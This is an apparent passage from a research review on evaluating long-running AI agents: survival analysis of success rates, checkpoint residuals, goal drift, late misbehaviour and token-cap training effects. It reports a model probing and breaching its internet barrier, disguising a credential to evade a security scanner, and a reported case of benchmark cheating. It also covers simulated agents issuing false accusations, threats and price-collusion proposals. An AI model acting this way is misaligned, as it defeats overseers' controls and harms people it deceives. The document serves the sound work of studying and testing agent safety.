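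OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports success falling more slowly, as tasks get longer, than a constant hazard predicts. In October 2026 OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that take four to eight. With a constant hazard, the second figure would be about 21%. Success varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that runs and serves models. This variation could explain the slow decline even if the hazard within each task never changes.

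### Two kinds of task

Suppose that at every length, half of the tasks are easy and half are hard. The agent's chance of failing is a constant 10% per hour on easy tasks and a constant 50% per hour on hard ones.

| Human time | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Success on all tasks | Apparent chance of failing in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
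| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 13% | 43% | 19% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 6% | 36% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 0.4% | 22% | 11% |

No task's hazard falls as the agent goes on, but an evaluator who saw only the success rates for all tasks combined would conclude that the hazard falls from 30% an hour to 11%. Nearly all the successes on long tasks come from the easy half, so the average increasingly reflects the easy tasks' low hazard.

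Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. Let k be the shape of the hazard within a single task, with the same meaning as κ in the Weibull formula. Zhao shows that if tasks also differ in difficulty, a METR-type curve with slope β can come from any k equal to or above β. A curve with β = 0.8 could therefore come from a hazard that falls slightly within each task (k = 0.8), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k = 2).

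A Weibull fit has the same limitation, since a fitted κ of 0.6 shows only that k is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and varying difficulty, an ordinary Weibull fit gave κ = 0.53, below the range Hamilton reported for the strongest models. Hamilton's results therefore don't show that the hazard falls within a task.

### Running the same task twice

Repeated runs of the same tasks provide the missing information. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the agent succeeds in 36% of runs on four-hour tasks. If all four-hour tasks were equally hard, it would succeed in both of two runs on 13% of them. But it succeeds in both runs on 43% of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones, for an average of 22%.

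That is also its success rate for a single run on eight-hour tasks. With a constant hazard, getting through a four-hour task twice is exactly as likely as getting through an eight-hour task of the same difficulty once. If the hazard rises within a task, two four-hour runs are safer than one eight-hour run, and if it falls, they are riskier. Zhao's formula covers all three cases:

(chance that two runs both succeed at length t) = S(2^(1/k) × t).

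For METR's curve with β = 0.8, the formula gives these figures at the 50% horizon.

| Hazard within each task | k | Both runs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0.8 | 33% |
| Constant | 1 | 36% |
| Rises | 2 | 43% |
| Every task always or never solved | Infinite | 50% |

METR's description of GPT-5 allows a rough check. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, the agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, two runs would both succeed on about 42% of all tasks, close to the figure for a rising hazard. Zhao also cites *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), in which Drew Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of a task all ended the same way in 83% of cases in METR's data, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

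Zhao's own test estimates 1/k, which is below 1 if the hazard rises and above 1 if it falls. Runs launched together may share a fault, which would make their results agree and look like a rising hazard, so Zhao also paired runs from different batches. With those pairs, the estimate for GPT-5 in METR's original data was 0.30, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.54. The five strongest models in the original data all had intervals entirely below 1 in this test, as did three of the five that Zhao could test this way in TH1.1. No model in either dataset had an interval entirely above 1.

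The evidence for a rising hazard is weaker than these counts suggest. When Zhao used only the TH1.1 tasks with measured human times, none of the ten strongest models had an interval below 1. The method also assumes that a two-hour task is like the first two hours of a longer one, which METR's data can't confirm. Zhao points out that a task's difficulty for an agent may simply grow faster than the time it takes a person.

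Nguyen and Fithian found that the time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI models. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models, while longer tasks get steadily harder. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, though both horizons grew tenfold.

A token limit could also make the hazard appear to rise. If a task needs more tokens than the limit allows, every run fails, and longer tasks are more likely to exceed the limit. Zhao's test would then indicate a rising hazard even if the agent made no more mistakes late in a task than early on. The paper examines five possible sources of error, but token limits aren't among them.

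### Starting from checkpoints

An evaluator can test the later part of a task directly by starting the agent there. *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing these runs with full runs.

The evaluator first divides a long task into stages, each with its own test, and decides in advance what the agent will start with at each stage. This includes the state of the files, the conversation history, the information about the goal and the budget. The same agent then attempts each stage from its checkpoint, with all earlier stages already done correctly. If qᵢ is its success rate at stage i, the predicted success rate for the whole task is the product:

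P(expected) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

The evaluator then runs the whole task from the beginning and calculates what the paper calls the horizon residual:

Γ = ln[P(expected) / P(observed)].

A residual of zero means that full runs succeed as often as expected from the success rates of the separate stages, and a positive residual means they succeed less often. For example, an agent that makes each of four repairs with 80% success should complete all four 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If it does so only 10% of the time, the residual is 1.41, and full runs succeed about a quarter as often as expected. Having more chances to fail can explain the drop from 80% to 41%, but not the further drop to 10%. The agent may have damaged the code with an earlier repair or lost track of its goal in a long conversation. The residual doesn't show which of these happened, so Peng and colleagues recommend further experiments,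 such as clearing the history partway through.

Results from other benchmarks suggest the extra drop can be large. In ChainSWE, a benchmark of chained software bugs, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when each one started from correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. Almost half of the later failures (318 of 663) were on bugs the same systems had solved from correct code.

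In SWE-Milestone, one agent scored 93.2% on a project when it started each milestone from a correct version and 21.1% when it worked continuously. Peng and colleagues caution that the separate scores must be combined before they can be compared with the continuous one. As a rough estimate, suppose the project has 14 milestones, which is the benchmark's average, and the agent has a 93.2% chance of completing each one but must stop after its first failure. It would complete about 61% of them on average. If the score measures the share of milestones completed, compounding alone can't explain a score of 21.1%.

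The evaluator must multiply the success rates within each task before averaging across tasks. In the example with easy and hard tasks, the average success rate for one hour is 70%, and raising it to the fourth power predicts 24% for four hours, but the real figure is 36%. The agent would seem to do better than expected on long tasks only because the evaluator averaged first. The product also doesn't account for the chance that an agent in a full run goes back and repairs an earlier mistake. A correct but unusual solution to one stage may also not fit the checkpoint for the next.

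The method also needs many runs. Peng and colleagues give an approximate variance for the residual:

Var(Γ) ≈ sum over i of (1 − qᵢ)/(mᵢqᵢ) + (1 − P)/(m₀P),

where mᵢ is the number of runs at stage i, m₀ is the number of full runs and P is the observed success rate. With 20 runs at each of the four repair stages and 20 full runs, the 95% interval for the residual of 1.41 is about 0.02 to 2.8. Even a fourfold shortfall would barely be distinguishable from none. With 100 full runs, the interval narrows to between 0.7 and 2.1.

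Token budgets can also distort the comparison. Suppose each of the four repairs takes about 1 million tokens from a fresh start. Since token use grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, all four repairs in one run would take about 16 million tokens, unless the scaffold shortened the conversation. An evaluator who set the limit at 4 million, the sum for the separate stages, would cut off agents that had made no mistakes, and those failures would appear in the residual as if the length of the task had caused them.

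## Behaviour that appears late in long runs

Cutting a run short can hide later misbehaviour as well as later success, so a safety test that stops early can make the agent look better behaved than it is.

Some unwanted behaviour depends on what happened earlier in the run, so a short test can't produce it. An agent may keep pursuing a temporary aim after it should have returned to its real one, or respond to a long series of setbacks with threats. It may look for a way around a security barrier only after many failed attempts to get through. It may also lose an instruction. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, points out that software that trims an agent's history to what the task needs may drop a safety rule that hasn't come up yet. AISI's scaffold summarised the conversation once it passed 130,000 tokens, so a test that stays below that length can't show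 whether the summary keeps such a rule.

### Goal drift

Goal drift is an agent's tendency to move away from its assigned goal over time. To measure it, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated stock portfolio. The agent's standing instructions set a goal, such as keeping the companies' carbon emissions as low as possible. Each round covered one trading quarter, in which the agent read the news, called several tools and bought or sold stocks. Low-emission stocks and high-profit stocks were separate groups, so you could tell from the agent's purchases which goal it was following, regardless of what it claimed.

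The drift score compares each run with a baseline run in which nothing pulls the agent away from its goal. If the agent puts 80% of its money into the right stocks in the baseline and 60% in the test, the score is 0.2.

In one test, the agent spent 30 quarters receiving investors' emails and critical news articles meant to make it change its goal. The four models drifted very little once their instructions stated firmly that they had only one goal. They had more trouble when the instructions told them to pursue profit first and return to cutting emissions when the fund reached a certain size. Every model drifted more after a longer profit phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a phase of 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly after 64 quarters, or over 90,000 tokens, because it kept some profitable stocks that it should have sold.

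The larger number of tokens in longer runs doesn't seem to be what causes drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one message of equal length that repeated a single token, most of the drift disappeared. When they kept the phase but replaced the agent's replies with random text, drift rose with the number of replies replaced. They concluded that agents were mainly copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant.

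Those four models date from 2024, and newer ones do much better on the same test. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4o mini drifted over 30 quarters of pressure, but the newer models showed only minor fluctuations. In the two-phase test, most models still drifted more after a first phase of 32 quarters than after one of 16. Several detected the change of goal but didn't fully act on it.

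Models of that generation therefore rarely drift within 30 quarters unless the task requires a change of course. Nobody knows what they would do after 300, since neither experiment ran that long. Arike and colleagues had already warned in 2025 that their simulation was too simple for the strongest models and recommended longer and harder tasks. The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (September 2026) describes two proposed remedies: splitting a long-term goal into shorter ones, and training agents to reassess their course at intervals. The literature it cites contains no benchmark that tests whether either remedy keeps an agent to its goal over hours or days.

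### Breakdowns in a simulated business

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests agents on a much longer job, running a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays a daily fee of $2, and must order stock by email, refill the machine and set prices. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and typically uses about 25 million tokens, though the agent can see only the last 30,000 at any time. The score is the agent's net worth at the end.

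Each part of the job is easy, yet every model had runs that collapsed. The table gives the average day sales stopped and the average day the agent's memory became full.

| Model | Sales stopped (day) | Memory full (day) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | 86 | 52 |
| GPT-4o | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 25 | 111 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8 | 32 |

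If a full memory caused the collapse, sales should have stopped at around the time it filled up. Across all nine models, the correlation between those two times was only 0.17. The table also shows how much the right test length depends on the model. On average, a 30-day test would have ended ten weeks before Sonnet's sales stopped and three weeks after Haiku's.

In its shortest run, Sonnet assumed an order had arrived when it was still on its way, and so couldn't refill the machine. It announced a critical failure at message 193 and the closure of the business at message 245. The daily fee continued, and at message 359 Sonnet reported a financial crime to the FBI. A limit of 300 messages would have ended the run before the accusation.

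In one of Haiku's runs, the agent believed that a supplier had taken its money and sent nothing, although the goods had arrived. It sent the supplier a legal threat every day. The first threats gave 30 days' notice, and by message 1,460 the notice was down to one second. Other runs recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245, but around message 1,081 it worked out what had gone wrong and started selling again. A test that stopped at 1,000 messages would have missed this recovery.

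Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, used a version of the simulation in which several agents, typically four, compete at the same location for a year. They classified 2,583 emails that agents from 13 models sent one another in 20 runs, and counted an email as misaligned if it contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude on prices. The agents' instructions neither encouraged nor forbade any of this. Overall, 12.6% of the emails were misaligned, and every run had some. Two other models that repeated the classification gave shares of 11.5% and 10.4%.

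Li and colleagues expected misalignment to rise over the year, but it fell. The odds that an email was misaligned dropped by about 10% every 30 days, leaving them at roughly a quarter of their starting value after twelve months. If a fifth of emails were misaligned in the first days, about 6% would be by the end. A one-month test would have overstated the rate for the year. Individual agents also improved over time, so the worst ones going bankrupt can't fully explain the trend. The odds were 1.65 times as high if the other agent had recently sent a misaligned email, and 1.58 times as high if the sender was short of stock, though the second effect was weaker and no longer significant with the other two classifiers.

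Most of the false claims (84.5%) concerned payments or deliveries that the agent had supposedly made. An agent needs some history before it can misstate what it has done, so a test of a few steps would miss most of these claims. But the falling trend suggests that a few simulated weeks would be enough to find them. Most of the claims may also have been honest mistakes. The agents' recorded reasoning was available for 218 misaligned emails, and it confirmed a misaligned intention in only 33. The true number may be higher, because the logs contain only summaries of the reasoning.

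### A long-running model at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes failures in real work rather than a simulation. OpenAI had given some staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one case the model was instructed to post its results only in an internal channel, but it followed the rules of a public benchmark, which call for posting on a public site. It spent an hour looking for a weakness in the barrier that kept it off the internet, found one, and published the results.

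In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a credential to access other systems' private solutions. The model then disguised the credential so that the scanner no longer recognised it. Each action could look acceptable on its own, so checking actions one at a time was not enough to catch the sequence.

OpenAI's tests before deployment had not captured these failures. A test with a 15-minute limit, the median on Terminal-Bench 2.0, would have ended while the model was still looking for a way out. Testers might still have seen a warning sign, because the model kept trying at barriers where earlier models had stopped. The breach depended on both the hour and the model's persistence, since an older model would probably have given up in the same time.

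OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on the incidents and added a monitor that reviews whole runs and can pause them. It then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. Replays are a fairly weak test because, as OpenAI notes, the model doesn't always try the same thing again. The account is good evidence that such behaviour occurs, but it gives no number of runs, hours or incidents, so readers can't tell how often it happens or how far into a run.

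### Measuring the time to the first failure

Researchers who have logs of many runs can estimate both with survival analysis. The event is now the first misbehaviour instead of the first success, and a run that ends without one is right-censored. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share of runs that have not misbehaved by step t is

S(t) = product over all steps u up to t of (1 − d_u / n_u),

where d_u is the number of runs that first misbehave at step u, and n_u is the number that were still running at that step and had not yet misbehaved.

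Suppose 5 of 100 runs misbehave at step 10, another 45 reach their budget at step 50, and 5 of the remaining 50 misbehave at step 60. Then S(60) = 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, so the estimated risk of misbehaviour in a 60-step run is 14.5%. Counting the bad runs gives 10%, which is too low because it treats the 45 cut-off runs as if they had reached step 60 without misbehaving.

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied this method to 84,540 runs of a test modelled on the Stanford marshmallow experiment, in which children could have one treat now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, the agent either waits or takes the smaller reward, which ends the run. An agent that never takes it receives the larger reward and is censored at step 20. The prompts varied the agent's persona (such as a child or somebody who craves sweets), whether it could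 see other agents' choices, and whether it had to question itself before deciding. The eight models tested, including GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, are all much less capable than the strongest models of 2026.

To separate the effects of these conditions, Bogdanov and colleagues fitted a discrete-time hazard model:

ln[h(t) / (1 − h(t))] = α(t) + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here h(t) is the chance that an agent takes the reward at step t if it has waited until then. The term α(t) gives each step its own baseline risk, and each β raises or lowers that risk when condition x applies. A child persona multiplied the odds of taking the reward by 8.65 compared with an adult persona, so a 0.5% chance at a given step would become about 4%. Compulsory self-questioning raised the odds by 10%, and seeing other agents' choices made no difference.

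The risk of giving in was by far the highest at the first step, when about 6.2% of agents gave in. Over the whole run 17.6% did, so the average hazard after the first step was only 0.7% per step. (The raw count, 14,025 of 84,540, is 16.6%, so 17.6% is probably an average over experimental conditions.) The paper also gives a median time of about 17 steps for the runs that gave in, but this can't be right. If 82.4% of agents waited to the end and the average over all runs was 16.5 steps, those that gave in must have waited fewer than five steps on average.

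GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low risk of failure throughout, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly at the start. For Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small, the risk rose a second time towards the end, which a ten-step test would probably have missed.

A companion study suggests that the early failures come mostly from the prompt. Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung (2026), in *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs*, ran 19,200 trials using only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. In these trials, 12.5% of agents gave in at the first step, about half of the 24.1% that gave in overall. When the researchers removed the personas, almost every agent waited to the end.

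### What 20 steps leave open

In the marshmallow test, an agent's history consists of its decisions to wait, and copying them is the right thing to do. Copying earlier behaviour was the wrong thing to do in the two-phase trading test, so the falling risk in the marshmallow test may not mean that an agent which behaves well at first will go on behaving well in other tests. GPT-4o mini gave in only about 15 times in roughly 10,000 runs of the marshmallow test, yet it drifted the most of the four models in the 2025 trading experiment.

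The runs are also too short to show what happens after step 20. If the hazard stayed at 0.7% per step, 24% of agents would still be waiting at step 200. If it fell to zero after step 20, 82% would be. The data are consistent with both. The agents' instructions also told them that the wait would last 20 minutes, one per step, so they may be less willing to wait in a job with no fixed end. Finally, taking the smaller reward is permitted and harms nobody, so it is at best a proxy for misbehaviour.

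Its advantage is that the event is unmistakable, because the agent must use a fixed phrase. In more complex settings, researchers have to define the event themselves. *CONSCIENTIA* (2026), a simulation of agents finding their way around New York, records when an agent is first exposed to a billboard and treats a run with no exposure as censored. For breakdowns like those in Vending-Bench, *Beyond pass@1* (2026) proposes measuring how varied an agent's tool calls are within a moving window of the run, which can show when a breakdown happened without anyone reading the log.

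### How many steps to watch

Suppose an agent has a constant hazard of 0.001, a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step of doing something harmful for the first time. An evaluator runs 50 tests of 50 steps each, or 2,500 steps in all. The chance that no test shows the behaviour is 0.999^2500, or 8%. A user who gives the same agent one job of 2,000 steps has an 86% chance of seeing it (1 − 0.999^2000).

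So the evaluator would probably catch the failure. With a constant hazard, the chance of seeing it depends only on the total number of steps, so many short runs are as good as a few long ones. But only about 5% of the 50-step runs would go wrong, and a reader who took 5% as the agent's failure rate would greatly underestimate the risk in the 2,000-step job.

A test with no incidents is even easier to misread. After 2,500 steps without an incident, the evaluator can with 95% confidence rule out only hazards above about 0.0012 per step. A hazard just below that would still cause an incident in 91% of 2,000-step jobs. To rule out, with the same confidence, hazards that would cause an incident in more than 5% of those jobs, the evaluator would need about 117,000 incident-free steps, or more than 2,300 runs of 50 steps.

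These calculations assume that the agent is as likely to misbehave at step 15 as at step 1,500. If the behaviour can't begin before step 200, no number of 50-step runs will reveal it. The table compares the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once under three assumptions.

| Chance of first misbehaving | 50 runs of 50 steps | One run of 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 at every step | 92% | 86% |
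| Zero up to step 200, then 0.001 at every step | 0% | 83% |
| 5% at the first step, then zero | 92% | 5% |

In the last row, the long run is the worse test because each run has only one first step. An evaluator with only the 50 short runs would find about as many incidents in the first row as in the last, although the two agents pose very different risks on a long job. Recording the step at which each incident happened would tell them apart, since the incidents in the first row would be spread over the run and those in the last row would all be at the start.

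Short runs are cheaper, which encourages evaluators to use them. If each step adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, the agent reads about 130 million tokens across the 50 short runs and 4 billion in the single long run. A scaffold that summarises the conversation whenever it reaches 130,000 tokens would limit the long run to about 260 million at most. The test would then also measure the effect of whatever the summaries leave out, which is an advantage if the agent will use the same scaffold in practice.

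### Why checkpoints don't help

Partial credit gives some information about a cut-off run, but only about progress on the task. It can't score a harmful action that the agent would have taken after the cut-off. It also usually misses harmful actions taken before the cut-off, because designers write checkpoints for the work they asked for.

In Vending-Bench, for example, Sonnet's run with the FBI report appears to be the one that ended with a net worth of $476, Sonnet's lowest score. An agent that did nothing for twelve days would also have $476, the initial $500 minus twelve daily fees, so the score doesn't distinguish an idle agent from one that makes false accusations to the police.

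Checkpoints can reward misbehaviour. A checklist based on the public benchmark's rules would have given OpenAI's model credit for posting its results on the public site, even though posting them there was the breach. Similarly, METR would have measured a longer time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol if it had counted the model's cheating as success.

Evaluators can add checks for things the agent must not do, as *Bank-World* does when it sets the score to zero after a serious violation. Such checks work for the harms their designers listed, as long as the checks examine the record of the run, because a threatening email may leave no trace in the final state. Even then, they cover only the steps the agent took before the run ended.

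### Early faults and late harm

Much of this evidence supports the view that a run's length matters less than its content. Four of Gemini 1.5 Flash's five Vending-Bench runs failed within a few days. The agents in the marshmallow test mostly gave in early, misaligned emails became rarer over the year, and newer models didn't drift in 30 quarters. For faults like these, an evaluator learns more from many varied short tests than from a few long ones.

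But a fault that begins early may cause harm much later. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) measured how often one mistake follows another in software and computer-use tasks. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Invalid commands and repeated actions usually resulted from a fault several steps earlier. When nothing was visibly broken, agents noticed their mistake in only about one run in seven.

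These are ordinary errors rather than misbehaviour, but Sonnet's breakdown followed the same course. It began with a wrong belief about a delivery and led to the report to the FBI hundreds of messages later. A short test could have caught the wrong belief, but an evaluator would have had no reason to treat it as a safety problem.

Evaluators can also test late behaviour without a long run by giving the agent a ready-made history, much as Peng and colleagues start agents from checkpoints. Menon and colleagues had newer models take over a trading run for ten more quarters after GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which hadn't drifted in their own runs, continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the original goal. In a second simulation, where agents decide the order in which a hospital sees patients, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable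 drift after taking over.

A history the agent didn't produce may not affect it the way its own would. In the 2025 experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the wrong stocks when it continued GPT-4o mini's runs, though it never did so in its own. The evaluator must also know in advance which situations to put into the history. OpenAI learned which situations mattered only after its staff had watched the model in long, monitored runs, and it then built new tests from what they had seen.

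## Models trained under a cut-off

Developers also set budgets when they train models. A cut-off then changes the model itself, whereas in the evaluations discussed so far it only ended the agent's run. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the behaviour that earned high rewards more likely. Long attempts use a lot of compute, so developers cap them and have to decide what reward an unfinished attempt gets. That choice affects how the model behaves in later tests with larger budgets.

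### Treating the limit as an ending

Many reinforcement-learning methods train a value function V, which estimates how much reward the agent will still collect from a given state. After each action, the method moves V towards a target:

target = r + γV(s′),

where r is the reward for the action, s′ is the state that follows, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less. If the task ends with that action, no reward can follow and the target is simply r. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues described a common error, which is to use r alone when a run reaches a time limit, although the task could have continued.

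Suppose a simulated robot earns 1 point for each step it stays upright, and it could stay upright forever. With γ = 0.99, the true value of its state is 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. At the last step before the time limit, the target r + γV(s′) is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, while r alone is 1. The state looks the same at that step as at any other, so V averages both kinds of target. If runs last 100 steps, one step in a hundred is the last, and V settles at about 50, the solution of V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V. That is about half the true value, even though the robot never fell.

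Pardo and colleagues recommended using r + γV(s′) as the learning target at the cut-off if the time limit exists only to make training practical. If the limit is part of the task, a cut-off is a true ending, and the agent should receive the remaining time as an input so it can act accordingly.

Language models often receive a reward only for the final result. Suppose a model hits its token limit halfway through a proof that it would have completed correctly 60% of the time. With no discounting (γ = 1), the training target at that point is 0 if the cut-off counts as an ending and 0.6 if it doesn't. Counting the cut-off as an ending trains the model on the same mistake an evaluator makes by treating a cut-off run as proof of inability.

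### Budget internalization

*Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin et al., 2026) measured how a training cap changes the way three small reasoning models answer questions. It tested single answers, not agent runs. The training method, GRPO, has no value function. The model answered each training question eight times, and training reinforced the answers that scored above the group's average. A correct answer scored 1, and a wrong or unfinished one scored 0.

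If two of the eight answers are short and correct and the other six hit the cap, the average reward is 0.25. GRPO subtracts this average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the two short answers about +1.7 each and the other six about −0.6 each. An answer cut off one line before the right result gets the same −0.6 as one that was making no progress.

The team deliberately set caps shorter than the answers the models normally write. Qwen3.5-4B was capped at 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, and Gemma4-E2B and Nemotron-3-Nano-4B at 1,000 or 2,000. Before training, Qwen's median answer to the training questions was about 19,000 tokens, and 79% of its answers would have exceeded 8,000. The main test was 60 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the base model (Qwen before this training) hit the limit in all of its AIME answers. That share was 95% with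 a limit of 8,000 and 7% with a limit of 64,000.

| Token limit in the test | Base model | Trained with a 4,000-token cap | Trained with an 8,000-token cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1.1% | 35.9% | 24.3% |
| 8,000 | 7.8% | 44.3% | 50.2% |
| 16,000 | 38.9% | 47.6% | 53.7% |
| 32,000 | 65.6% | 48.1% | 53.7% |
| 64,000 | 78.3% | 48.1% | 53.7% |

Training under a 4,000-token cap raised one model's accuracy from 1% to 36% when it was tested with 4,000 tokens, but lowered it from 78% to 48% when it was tested with 64,000. An evaluator who tested only with 4,000 tokens would miss the loss. Across the six combinations of the three models and the training caps, training raised accuracy by 10.9 to 42.4 points at the training cap and lowered it by 13.1 to 30.2 points at the largest budget. The team trained each combination three times, and all 18 runs showed both effects.

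After training, the models rarely used the extra tokens. With 64,000 available, Qwen wrote 27,300 on average before training under the 4,000-token cap and 5,000 afterward. Zavidnyi and colleagues use the term "budget internalization" for this loss of benefit from a larger budget.

Part of the gain at small budgets came from learning to answer before the cut-off. When the team stopped the base model after about 4,000 tokens and made it answer at once, its score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, rose from 4% to 60%. The model trained under the 4,000-token cap scored 67%. On AIME, a forced answer raised the base model's score from 0.6% to only 9.4%, compared with 36% for the trained model, so training also taught the model to solve some of these problems in fewer tokens.

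The loss at large budgets was also smaller outside mathematics. With 64,000 tokens, the Qwen model trained under the 8,000-token cap scored 2.2 points below the base model on GPQA-Diamond and 1.0 below on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. It wrote less than half as much as the base model on GPQA-Diamond and about a fifth as much on LiveCodeBench, and many users would accept the lower scores for that reduction. The LiveCodeBench result may understate the loss, because the base model still hit the limit in 45% of its answers and might have scored higher with more tokens.

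Zavidnyi and colleagues also checked whether the trained model was merely stopping too soon. They removed its final answer, added the word "Wait" and had it continue, up to four times. Its AIME score with 64,000 tokens didn't change, and they concluded that training had done more than teach the model to stop early. But the model added only about 2,600 tokens, while the base model normally writes 22,000 more than the trained one, so the experiment didn't test what much longer reasoning would have achieved.

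### Which answers the training rewards

To find the cause, the team changed one part of Qwen's training at a time, keeping the 8,000-token cap. The table shows how many points each version scored above or below the base model on AIME. Each row comes from a single training run.

| Change to the training | Tested with 8,000 tokens | Tested with 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | +41.3 | −22.3 |
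| Extra penalty for answers close to the cap | +35.0 | −28.8 |
| Cut-off answers left out of the update | +29.2 | −19.1 |
| Strong penalty for moving away from the base model | +23.2 | −8.6 |
| Easier questions (24% of answers exceed the cap) | +11.6 | −6.8 |
| Forced answer after the cut-off | −2.2 | −1.6 |

Leaving cut-off answers out of training removed the undeserved penalty but hardly reduced the accuracy loss at 64,000 tokens. The remaining answers were those short enough to finish, so training probably still favoured short answers. Evaluators who discard cut-off runs introduce a similar bias. Forcing the model to answer nearly eliminated the loss, but it also eliminated the gain at 8,000 tokens. None of the changes kept both the full gain at 8,000 tokens and the base model's accuracy at 64,000.

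The effect can also occur without reinforcement learning. The team trained Qwen to imitate its own correct answers. When it imitated answers that had ended naturally within 4,000 tokens, its score with a 64,000-token limit rose by 4.3 points. When it imitated longer answers that the team had cut at 4,000 tokens and forced to a conclusion, its score fell by 38.4 points. Training on short answers was therefore harmful only when the cap had interrupted the reasoning.

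Zavidnyi and colleagues tried a rough version of Pardo and colleagues' advice to tell the agent about the limit, and it didn't help. They trained a version of Qwen with prompts that always stated a budget of 4,000 tokens. Tested with 64,000 tokens and no stated budget, it scored 52.2%, compared with 76.1% for the base model. Since the stated budget never varied, nothing in training pushed the model to make its behaviour depend on it. They suggest training with several different budgets but haven't yet tried it.

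### Training with 1,024 tokens

In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried something closer to r + γV(s′). They also studied single answers to mathematics questions, using a model with 4 billion parameters. They trained a critic, a value function that estimates from the answer so far how likely it is to end up correct. They then froze the critic and used its estimate as the reward, so a promising unfinished answer could earn credit.

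This works only if the critic can judge unfinished answers. Given two attempts at the same question, it picked the successful one 84% of the time after 4,096 tokens, but only 60% of the time after 1,024 tokens, which is not much better than guessing.

Li and colleagues tested their models with a limit of 12,288 tokens, well above the training caps, to measure what the models could do with room to reason. In one run they trained with a cap of 1,024 tokens, and only 0.7% of the starting model's answers finished within it. The training solve rate more than tripled, from 5.5% to 19.3%, while accuracy in the 12,288-token test fell from 49.1% to 39.1%. A developer who looked only at the training score would have thought the model had improved.

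The cut-off may not be the only cause of the fall. This run used the critic's raw estimate as the reward, which favours short answers. In an earlier run with a raw estimate and a cap of 8,192 tokens, answers became 73% shorter and accuracy fell by 17 points within 100 training steps. In the 1,024-token run, the critic's average estimate was also about 0.4 above the actual solve rate. One likely reason is that the critic had learned to predict success with at least 5,120 tokens, so it gave credit for answers the model had no room to complete.

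Li and colleagues then corrected the reward for length, reduced it to pass or fail, and trained with a cap of 4,096 tokens. About half of the answers in training were unfinished, yet accuracy in the 12,288-token test averaged 47.6% over the run. A model trained under the same cap with an ordinary answer checker averaged 46.6%. The starting model scored about 47.4%, so these runs suggest that the critic's reward did no harm, but they are weaker evidence that it helped.

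The starting model also did little long reasoning, because earlier training with caps of 8,192 and then 5,120 tokens had shortened its answers from about 8,700 tokens to 3,800. That training improved its accuracy, but the improvement may not hold at larger budgets, because the model had previously hit the 12,288-token limit in nearly half of its answers. In the experiments by Zavidnyi and colleagues, Qwen's losses appeared only above 16,000 tokens.

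### What developers do with unfinished agent runs

Developers training agents have to choose both a cap and a reward for the runs that reach it. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained agents to use tools safely. They used a checklist to score each finished run between −1 and 1, depending on which tools the agent used, what it entered into them, how it replied and whether it was helpful. A run that doesn't finish within the token limit gets a fixed −0.5, because they consider such runs too incomplete to score reliably.

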